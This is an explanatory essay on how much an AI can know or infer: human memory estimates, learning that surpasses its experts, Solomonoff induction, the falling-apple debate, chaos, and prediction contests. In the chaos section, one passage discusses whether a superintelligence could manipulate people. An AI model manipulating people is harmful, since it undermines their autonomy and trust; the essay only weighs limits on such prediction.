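The output limit hardly matters when a model uses a search tool, because a short query can bring in a long document. Picking one document out of a billion takes 30 bits, which two tokens could carry in principle. The harder problem is getting the search system to return the right document.

Many systems therefore use embeddings to select a few candidates and then have a stronger model read them. The stronger model can put the candidates in a better order, but it can't recover a document that the embedding search missed. If the search finds only 20% of the right documents, as on LIMIT, even a perfect reader can't identify more than that 20%. A model that can search again with different words, or use both embeddings and word matching, has more chances to find the rest.

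External memory can also replace a chain of steps that a model would otherwise carry out internally. Yen and colleagues told models not to rely on code, to measure what the models could do by themselves. If allowed to use code, a model could write a short program that reads the list of swaps and updates the positions exactly. The same program would work for a thousand swaps or a million, so a model's low score on the cup task is a poor guide to what it could do with a programming tool.

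Notes are less reliable, because the model writes them before it is clear which details later steps will need. A summary of 1,000 tokens holds at most 17,000 bits, while 128,000 tokens of ordinary prose, at about 3 bits each, contain roughly 384,000 bits. By the data processing inequality, later steps that use only the summary cannot recover details it left out. If the system also keeps the original text, the model can reread it.

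## Can a model know more than the people it learned from?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. The data processing inequality implies that a model can't get more information about the world from this text than the text contains. But no single person knows everything in it, so a model could know more than any of the people who wrote it without violating the inequality. The simplest way would be to remember more than a person can, and several researchers have estimated how much a person can remember.

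### How much does a person remember?

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult holds about a billion bits in long-term memory. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the main method. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and minutes to days later they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions about it. Often, other people who hadn't seen or heard the material answered the same questions, to measure how many could be guessed. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the study time. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 hours a day for 70 years, that is about 3 billion bits. Landauer also took forgetting into account, and his various methods gave estimates around a billion. Merkle considers the figure accurate to within a factor of ten and notes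 that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an adult has learned about English. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. For each one, a learner has to store a sequence of sounds and a meaning. The sounds take only about 10 bits, because English words follow common sound patterns, and the meaning takes about 300. To estimate the second figure, they treated meanings as regions in a 300-dimensional space and used distances between words in a lexical database to estimate that learning a word removes about one bit of uncertainty per dimension. Meanings account for 12 million of the total 12.5 million bits, and syntax for fewer than 700 bits.

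The total therefore depends almost entirely on the model of meaning, and Mollica and Piantadosi give a range of 0.8 million to 41 million bits. The commentary *How much information is in a language?* welcomes the question but calls the assumptions unconvincing. The estimate also excludes facts about the world, so it doesn't measure everything a person knows.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how fast people process information. A good typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters per second. English carries about one bit per character, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, such as pressing another key rather than pressing the same key harder. Perception and memorisation are about as slow. A memory champion studied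 a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and later recalled its order, which carries 226 bits, a rate of about 18 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, a person would acquire about 30 billion bits.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would hold 2 trillion bits.

| What the estimate covers | Bits | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 1/160,000 |
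| An adult's long-term memory (Landauer) | about 1 billion | 1/2,000 |
| 100 years of intake at 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | about 30 billion | about 1/60 |
| All synapses in a brain, at 5 bits each (Zheng and Meister) | 500 trillion | 250 times as much |
| 100 years of raw sensory input at a billion bits per second | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 million times as much |

The figure for the model is extrapolated from much smaller networks. But even if the model stored only 0.05 bits per parameter, as it might after training on mostly junk text, it would hold 50 times Landauer's estimate. Models are also faster by Zheng and Meister's measure. A model that writes 100 tokens per second, at 3 bits each, produces 300 bits per second.

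### Why synapse counts reverse the comparison

The last two rows of the table measure something different from memory. Zheng and Meister multiplied the number of synapses (connections between neurons), about 10¹⁴, by the 5 bits needed to specify the strength of each. This assumes that every combination of strengths would give a working brain, so they call the result a vast overestimate. The review *Evolution of the human brain* gives a much lower estimate of 10 trillion bits, which is still five times the model's total.

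A synapse count corresponds to the size of a model's file. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits, about a thirtieth of the 500 trillion for synapses. The brain therefore has more raw capacity, though the model seems to hold more retrievable facts. Landauer drew the same distinction between capacity and memory in the title of a reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). By these figures, the brain has about 500,000 bits of synaptic capacity for every bit a person demonstrably remembers, while a model has 8 bits of file for every bit it stores. Landauer speculated that the brain's surplus is what lets people retrieve facts so flexibly.

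The amount of sensory input people receive is an even poorer measure of how much they know. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cones in one eye each transmit 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. The optic nerve carries at most a sixteenth of that, and people can report almost none of it later.

The most disputed question is whether people learn a lot that never shows up in such tests. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found Zheng and Meister's case convincing for conscious tasks, but that they had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand and walk. He said including those signals would give a far higher rate. Sauerbrei and a colleague published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, which Cook (2026) cites in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*.

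Zheng and Meister answer that unconscious learning may involve very little information. Kittens raised among vertical stripes, for example, develop a visual system adapted to a narrower range of angles, and specifying that range takes only two or three bits. But images contain much more learnable structure than a distribution of angles, and nobody knows how much of it a brain stores. The comparison therefore favors the model for facts that people can report but is inconclusive for everything a person has learned.

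### Pooling what different people know

Storage matters because it lets a model keep what many people wrote. Someone who read five tokens per second, day and night for 80 years, would get through about 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion used to train some models.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that imitating specialists can produce a better generalist. Suppose ten experts answer questions that each have 100 possible answers. Every expert knows a different tenth of the subject and guesses at random on the rest, so each gets 10.9% of all questions right. A model trained on their combined answers learns the average of their probabilities. For any question, it gives the right answer a probability of

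$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{100} = 0.109,$$

and each wrong answer a probability of 0.009. If the model samples answers with these probabilities, it does no better than a single expert. If it always picks the most probable answer, it gets every question right. Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the top option.

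The example works because the nine non-experts guess at random. If they all shared the same misconception, the wrong answer would have a probability of 0.9, and the model would choose it every time. A model can do better if the text identifies the speaker, because it can then learn to rely on the specialist.

Pooling can also connect facts that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson combined their published findings to reach a new conclusion, that fish oil might treat Raynaud's, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A model trained on both sets of papers could make the same connection if it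 recalled the two facts together.

### Averaging away individual errors

Even when no one is a specialist, a group can be more accurate than its members. Suppose n people estimate a number. They share a bias b, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of σ. The expected squared error of their average is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\text{average} - \text{truth})^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

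If σ is 10 and b is 2, one person is typically off by about 10.2 and the average of a hundred people by about 2.2. The average of a million people would still be off by about 2, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works for chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given ratings, board positions or rules. The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings they had estimated separately. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

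At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass those players, which agrees with another theorem in the paper. If every expert is equally likely to provide the answer to any question, a perfect imitator's average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's.

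Low temperature helped most in a small number of positions. For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, Stockfish estimated that low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. At low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues explain that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one.

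The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety among stronger players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. This explanation fits the results, but three models are too few to establish it. Even with the gain, the models play at the level of an ordinary amateur, and the researchers caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Chess programs got far beyond amateur level through search and self-play.

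In a 2025 follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the chess players with simulated experts who write about parts of an artificial network of facts. This let the researchers control what each expert knew, which is impossible with real text. They distinguish three ways a model can surpass its experts: removing their errors, choosing the right expert for a question, and combining facts from several experts to answer a question that none of them could. Diversity in the training data helped the models surpass the experts.

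### Finding signals that people don't notice

A model may also find a pattern that none of the people who produced the data knew about. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The network learned to predict a patient's sex, which ophthalmologists had been unable to do despite looking at such photographs for decades. It gave a random man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a random woman's 97% of the time. It also estimated age to within 3.3 years on average.

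Korot and colleagues (2021) later trained a network to identify sex from retinal photographs, using 84,743 images from UK Biobank, a large health study. It was correct on 86.5% of test photographs from the same source, but on only 78.6% of 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. If men and women are equally common and errors are equally likely for both, these figures correspond to about 0.43 and 0.25 bits per photograph, out of a possible one bit. At the hospital, accuracy was about 85% for eyes with a healthy fovea, the area of sharpest vision, but only 69% for eyes with disease there. The fovea therefore probably contributes to the signal, and a network can become much less reliable when patients differ from those in its training data.

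To find out how a network could tell male eyes from female eyes, Delavari and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of the image influenced it, listed 14 possible differences, and tested these on new photographs. Five remained after a second round of testing on further data. For example, male eyes on average had longer, more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had performed no better than chance before the training and did significantly better afterwards. So people could see at least part of the signal once they knew what to look for.

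Such a result is easy to misinterpret without this kind of follow-up. In 2017 Kuehlkamp and colleagues reported evidence that programs for inferring sex from pictures of the iris were relying partly on mascara. A network can use any difference that correlates with the label, including differences caused by the camera, the clinic or the patient's makeup.

The network also needed people to supply the answers. Medical records already listed each patient's sex, and training discovered the link between the records and the photographs, which was present in the data although nobody had described it.

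### Does predicting human text have a ceiling?

These examples involve narrow tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a more general argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that training on human text does not limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

His argument starts from the difference between writing plausible text and predicting a particular text. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of large primes, each followed by its two factors. The page is easy to write because the author can choose the primes and then multiply them. But the reader sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes have 100 digits, a model that can't factor the product needs about 324 bits to encode the first prime, even if it recognises primes perfectly. A model that can factor it needs only one bit, for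 the order of the two primes.

Less artificial texts have the same property. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, and a news story depends on events that its author only reported. Even an ordinary essay may contain a sentence that took an hour to write. Predicting such texts better requires a better model of whatever produced them, so the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond human ability. Yudkowsky concluded that predicting human text is harder than being a human, though he did not claim that GPT-4 had mastered it.

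The claim about the objective is sound. In a 2022 experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, people predicted the next token of web text less accurately than even small language models. But we can't infer how far training will get from the objective's lack of a ceiling. The reward for factoring is tiny compared with the tens of trillions of bits in a large training set. No known method can factor such numbers within the computation a model performs per token, so the text is effectively random to an observer with that little computation. A model that gets the factors only slightly wrong also gains almost nothing, so training can't build the ability gradually.

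Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, accepted that the training objective doesn't limit models to human ability but disputed the comparison with people. According to one influential theory, brains also learn by predicting their sensory input. Predicting it perfectly would require unlimited intelligence too, yet human intelligence is limited. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore weak evidence of how capable a particular learner will become, or how differently it will think.

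A model that predicts people very well may write no better than they do. A perfect predictor of weak chess players has to predict their blunders, and at a temperature of 1 it will blunder just as often. It may need to represent the strong move to judge how likely a weak player is to miss it, but nothing in pretraining makes it play that move. Low temperature, instructions or reinforcement learning might get it to play the strong move. Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes one supposed barrier, but whether a model surpasses people in a given field depends on what it learned and on whether later training gets it to use that knowledge.

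### What the training data can't supply

Until the 1980s, most medical texts blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A model trained on those texts could have averaged the opinions of thousands of doctors and still given the wrong cause, because the doctors shared the error. It might have done better by pooling pathologists' scattered reports of spiral bacteria in human stomachs. With enough stomach samples and patient records, a model might have found that the bacteria and ulcers tend to occur together.

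None of this would have shown that the bacteria cause ulcers. That took new evidence, including trials in which antibiotics prevented ulcers from coming back. A model could have proposed such a trial and estimated its chance of success, but the outcome wasn't in any text.

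## How much could an ideal reasoner infer from very little data?

Finding the cause of stomach ulcers required new observations. The number of observations needed to answer a question depends partly on how well the reasoner uses them, and Yudkowsky has argued that people use theirs very badly.

His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) describes a world in which the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. The first part of the message contains about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. After years of work, physicists have two theories, one of which treats the message as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second part arrives ten years later and rules out the other theory.

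Yudkowsky then claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Such a superintelligence revises its probabilities correctly after every observation. General relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the superintelligence would be directly considering it. Yudkowsky says it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

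In the story, Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. He argues only that these limits lie far above anything people achieve. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to them.

### Evidence in bits

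Suppose a reasoner compares two theories, A and B, in the light of data D. By Bayes's rule,

$$\log_2\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} \;=\; \log_2\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \;+\; \log_2\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

The last term is the evidence for A over B, in bits. If the reasoner initially considers A a million times less likely than B, about 20 bits of evidence for A will make them equally likely. A single uncompressed color pixel takes up 24 bits, and three frames of 640 by 480 pixels take up about 22 million, so three frames may seem enough to decide between any two theories of gravity.

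But a pixel is evidence only to the extent that the theories give it different probabilities. If A and B predict the frames equally well, the last term is zero, no matter how many pixels the frames contain.

### Solomonoff's prior and his bound

The reasoner also needs probabilities to start from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favors short programs. Pick a universal computer, one that can run any program, and give each string x the weight

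$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers every program p that makes the computer U print a string beginning with x, leaving out programs that merely add unused digits to a shorter one. ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. M(x) is roughly the chance that the computer prints x if coin flips supply its program. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the weights of the two possible continuations.

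This method has a remarkable guarantee. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. That program contributes at least 2⁻ᴷ to M, however much of the sequence has appeared, so the code length of the whole sequence under M is at most K bits. Because 1 − p is never more than −ln p, it follows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1 - M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr) \;\le\; K\ln 2,$$

where M(xₜ | x₍<t₎) is the probability the reasoner gave to the bit that actually came next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also gives Solomonoff's more general result for sequences with some randomness. If a computable distribution μ generates the data, then

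$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{a\in\{0,1\}}\bigl(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;<\; K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1),$$

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on μ.

For example, if a program of 10,000 bits generates an endless sequence, the errors in the first formula add up to at most 6,931. The reasoner gives the correct bit a probability of 50% or less at most 10,000 times, because each such mistake adds at least one bit to the code length.

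### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. In the example, all 10,000 mistakes could come in the first 10,000 bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore treats the result as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The bound also applies only to predictions, so a reasoner that predicts every frame correctly may not have found the physical law behind the frames.

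Real data are often only partly predictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, studied sequences in which a computable rule fixes some bits and the rest can be anything, such as a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before. The prediction error on the repeated bits still shrinks to zero. For some rules, however, the total error on the fixed bits has no upper limit, although the sum of the squared errors is bounded.

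A more basic problem is that no computer can carry out the method. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence it never learns, built by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing against it, so the sequence is computable. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's method can do so only because it isn't computable.

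The prior also depends on the choice of computer or programming language, as Kolmogorov complexity does, and this choice can determine the prediction when data are scarce. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that switches to ones after the tenth digit. In a language designed to favor the second program, that program could be shorter, and the reasoner would then expect a one next. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of computer makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

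Defenders of the method reply that different languages lead to the same predictions in the long run, and that computers can approximate the uncomputable prior. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because different computable approximations don't always converge on the same predictions. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee convergence for real reasoners, which have to use computable approximations.

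### What the falling apple shows

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal rejected Yudkowsky's claim. He took it to mean that three frames of a falling apple would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list of hypotheses, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly probable. He acknowledged that the story can be read as making a weaker claim.

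titotal agrees that the first few frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple rotates slightly, points near its center move farther across the picture than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A few more frames could show that it accelerates steadily. After that, however, new frames mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed.

Newton's law states that the attraction between two masses falls with the square of the distance between them. To see this in a falling apple, the reasoner would have to detect that gravity gets slightly stronger on the way down. Over a fall of height h at distance R from the center of the Earth, the relative change is

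$$\frac{\Delta g}{g} \approx \frac{2h}{R} = \frac{2\times 1\ \text{m}}{6{,}371{,}000\ \text{m}} \approx 3.1\times10^{-7},$$

or about 3 parts in 10 million for a one-metre fall. Compared with an apple under constant gravity, the real one is ahead by h²/3R at the bottom, which is about 52 nanometres. If 1,000 pixels cover the metre, this is one 19,000th of a pixel.

Suppose the reasoner can locate the apple to a hundredth of a pixel and already knows the exact acceleration at the top of the fall. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, one fall provides about 0.00002 bits of evidence for the inverse-square law over constant gravity. Collecting 10 bits would take about 500,000 falls, assuming independent errors and perfectly still air. Telling an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law would take even more, because their predicted changes, 2h/R and 3h/R, differ by only half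 as much as the predictions of the inverse-square law and constant gravity.

At 30 frames per second, an apple that starts from rest falls only about 2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. Three positions are just enough to calculate a starting position, a speed and a constant acceleration, which leaves no measurement to test whether the acceleration is constant.

General relativity is even further out of reach. At the end of a one-metre fall, the apple moves at 4.4 metres per second, and relativistic corrections to its motion are about v²/c², or 2 parts in 10¹⁶, which over a metre is less than the width of a proton. The evidence that historically favored Einstein over Newton came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and photographs taken during an eclipse showed that the Sun bends starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, or a two-thousandth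 of a degree.

### Simpler explanations of the same frames

Watching two apples fall might even count as evidence against Newton's law that all masses attract, because the apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. For two apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Each apple would move less than 3 trillionths of a metre towards the other during a one-metre fall, far less than the width of an atom. (titotal gives a smaller acceleration because he didn't divide the force by the mass of the apple, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force between the apples. To measure the attraction between objects on Earth, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a sensitive balance, with a cage around them to keep out air currents.

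To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. titotal considers other explanations simpler, such as the ground exerting a constant force on everything or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship.

The spaceship example also gives Yudkowsky some support. Einstein took the equivalence between gravity and acceleration as a starting point for general relativity, so a reasoner that thought of the spaceship might work out some of the theory's mathematics. But the frames wouldn't show that a planet was causing the acceleration.

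titotal also revealed that the two pictures in his essay were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A reasoner that trusted the pictures could therefore attribute physical laws to a scene that never followed them.

### How defenders replied

Defenders pointed out that a picture contains more information than the motion of an apple. Shadows reveal a light source, blurred edges reveal something about the lens, and the existence of a camera suggests that the laws of physics allow intelligent life. Even computer graphics carry information about real apples, because the artists had seen some. These clues would help a reasoner understand the scene, but inferring gravity from them is hard. For example, an ordinary webcam records light through three color filters, which is far too coarse to identify a spectrum.

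Defenders also argued that the inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. That is a good reason for the reasoner to list the law early among its hypotheses, but it would still have no evidence that gravity depends on distance at all.

The most interesting reply is that general relativity may be simpler than Newton's theory. Its equations are short for someone who knows the mathematics of curved space, and people may consider Newton's theory simpler only because they learn it first. One defender guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit in a program smaller than a kilobyte. Critics granted that general relativity might be simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electricity, but denied this for a reasoner with only three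 pictures.

To predict pixels, the program must describe the camera, the apple and their surroundings as well as the laws. An ideal reasoner might therefore prefer a program with the wrong laws if it is shorter overall. Nobody has calculated the lengths of these programs. Since the frames don't distinguish the two theories of gravity, the theories' relative probability depends entirely on the prior, and so partly on the programming language.

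### Listing a hypothesis and having evidence for it

Solomonoff's method gives every computable hypothesis some weight before any webcam data arrives. To the extent that general relativity can be written as a program, it is one of those hypotheses. In this sense Yudkowsky's claim is true of the ideal reasoner, but the reasoner would have the hypothesis without seeing the apple.

The frames could still raise the probability of general relativity considerably, by ruling out worlds where nothing moves or objects drift at constant speed. But they would do the same for Newton's theory and for a theory of constant downward force. If Newton's theory starts 100 bits ahead of general relativity in the prior, it will still be almost exactly 100 bits ahead after the third frame.

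This supports a cautious reading of the claim, that a superintelligence with enough time to explore mathematics might well think of general relativity early. Yudkowsky never wrote that it would believe the theory. The stronger claim that titotal attacked is wrong, because the frames contain almost no evidence that would single out Newton's law or Einstein's.

Satellite navigation has to correct for the effect of gravity on clocks, and a reasoner that gave general relativity a tiny probability would have no reason to make the correction. But having the theory among its hypotheses would let it design an experiment to test it, such as comparing a clock on a mountain with one in a valley. A better reasoner may therefore need fewer experiments than people did, but it would still need some.

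### Chaos

Even a reasoner that knows the laws exactly may be unable to predict what happens next. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and grows at a rate λ, it reaches an unacceptable size Δ after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Measuring ten times as precisely adds ln 10/λ to this time, however precise the measurement already was. If errors double every day, each tenfold gain in precision adds 3.3 days, and a millionfold gain adds only 20 days. Each doubling of the error in effect uses up one bit of the initial measurement.

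In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what intelligence can achieve. Every instrument has limited precision and every calculation has rounding errors. Even without these, quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it affects visible objects. They write that weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. That figure describes the simulations they had in mind and is not a proven limit, so better models and measurements might extend it somewhat.

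Some properties of a chaotic system may remain predictable. A reasoner may be unable to forecast rain on a given day next year but can still estimate how often it will rain. Heninger and Johnson note that even such statistics can be unpredictable if they change chaotically. A reasoner can also keep measuring, and hourly observations may be enough to steer a system although nobody can predict its state next month.

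Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because a superintelligence couldn't always predict their reactions. Single neurons can behave chaotically under some conditions, but Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows whether this makes a person's behavior unpredictable. Manipulation may also not require precise predictions, since an advertiser, for example, can profit from knowing how people usually react.

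### Computation time

Data can determine an answer that nobody has time to work out. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, uses the term "maximum inference" for everything that follows from the data, and argues that real systems fall far short of it. Its example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The map determines the answer, but 200 cities allow about 10³⁷² round trips, far too many to check one by one.

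The example also shows that such limits are easy to overstate. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, using methods that rule out most routes without checking them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* treats a couple of hundred cities as hopeless even for computers millions of times faster than today's. No known method is fast for every map, but a clever reasoner can do far better than brute force on many of them.

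Learned knowledge also saves computation, and the same essay describes it as inference done in advance. A child who has memorized the multiplication table no longer has to add repeatedly. The author therefore doubts that a system could be superintelligent while knowing nothing about the world. In a 2022 contest on the forum LessWrong, readers took only two days to find the short program that had generated an unexplained file. But the file used a standard computer format for numbers, which several of them recognized and a reasoner without that knowledge would have had to discover.

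Physics also limits storage and computation, but present machines are far from those limits. Under Rolf Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100, a processor from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, over 200 million times as much, though each operation erases many bits. Under Jacob Bekenstein's bound, a kilogram of matter in a sphere of one metre radius can hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits, while a kilogram of current solid-state drives holds roughly 10¹⁶. Under a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a kilogram could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its mass served as energy for computing, compared with 10¹⁵ for one H100. Nobody knows how to build anything close to these last two limits. Even a one-kilogram computer running at the Margolus–Levitin limit since the Big Bang could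 not have tried every 230-bit program, so it couldn't carry out Solomonoff's method by brute force.

### Questions a predictor can't answer about itself

Suppose a lamp turns on when a computer's screen shows "no" and turns off when the screen shows "yes". If someone asks the computer whether the lamp will be on, either answer will be wrong, no matter how much data the computer has or how fast its processor is.

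*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) turned this kind of problem into a general theorem. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration, including the question, and the conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup.

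For every device, there is a yes-or-no quantity that it can't infer. To see this, take

$$\Gamma(u) = -Y(u).$$

This quantity is 1 exactly when the device answers no. If someone asks the device whether the quantity equals 1, a correct answer would require Y = −Y, which is impossible. Wolpert applies the same argument to devices that observe or remember. The argument holds even in a universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty, and even for a device that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. It also holds if someone includes the right answer in the device's program.

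Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that a sufficiently informed intelligence could predict everything. But Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity with at least two possible values, some device can infer it. A second computer whose screen isn't connected to the lamp, for example, can predict the lamp correctly. The impossibility result rules out only a predictor that is right about everything, including its own answers, not one that predicts eclipses or falling apples. It matters in practice when a forecast changes what it describes, as when a published prediction of a bank's collapse leads customers to withdraw their money.

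## How are claims of superhuman knowledge tested?

The most direct test of whether a model knows more than people about a subject is to have both make predictions before seeing the answers.

### Prediction contests

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models on the task the models are pretrained for. Sixty people went through web pages guessing each next token, and saw the right token after each guess. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

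Some of the gap arises because people think in words, while many tokens are fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. Guessing the most likely token also doesn't measure the probabilities people assign to other tokens, so in a second experiment 54 people saw two candidate tokens and stated how likely each was to be the real one. From these answers, the researchers estimated that people would need a longer code for the text than a small GPT-2 model would. This estimate is less reliable, because it penalizes people heavily for misjudging probabilities and some participants found the scoring hard to understand.

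The result is superhuman performance on a narrow task. GPT-2 still wrote much worse than people did, since predicting a text is a different task from writing one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people, in which case the contest provides little evidence about other abilities, such as planning.

Predicting the results of experiments is closer to what people usually mean by knowledge. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and wrote a second version of each with a different but plausible result. In their test, BrainBench, experts and models had to pick the original. A model's pick was the version to which it assigned the shorter code length. The 171 experts were correct 63.4% of the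 time, and the models averaged 81.4%. If errors are equally likely whichever version is the original, an expert's choice provides about 0.05 bits of information about the true result, and a model's provides about 0.31.

A model could partly succeed by detecting that an altered abstract reads slightly oddly. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they must also have used the background and methods. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed scientific text also did very well. Models evidently don't need to read as people do, but the experiment doesn't show whether they learned neuroscience or the habits of people who write about it.

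Wen and colleagues (2025) held a similar contest on predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that they trained for the task and connected to a paper search was right on 64.4% of the pairs about language processing. Experts were right on 48.9%, slightly worse than chance. A model can therefore beat experts at a task where the experts do no better than guessing. Leading models without the special training also did no better than chance.

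### Exams written by specialists

Li's probes of obscure facts compare models only with each other. For a comparison with specialists, developers usually report scores on difficult exams.

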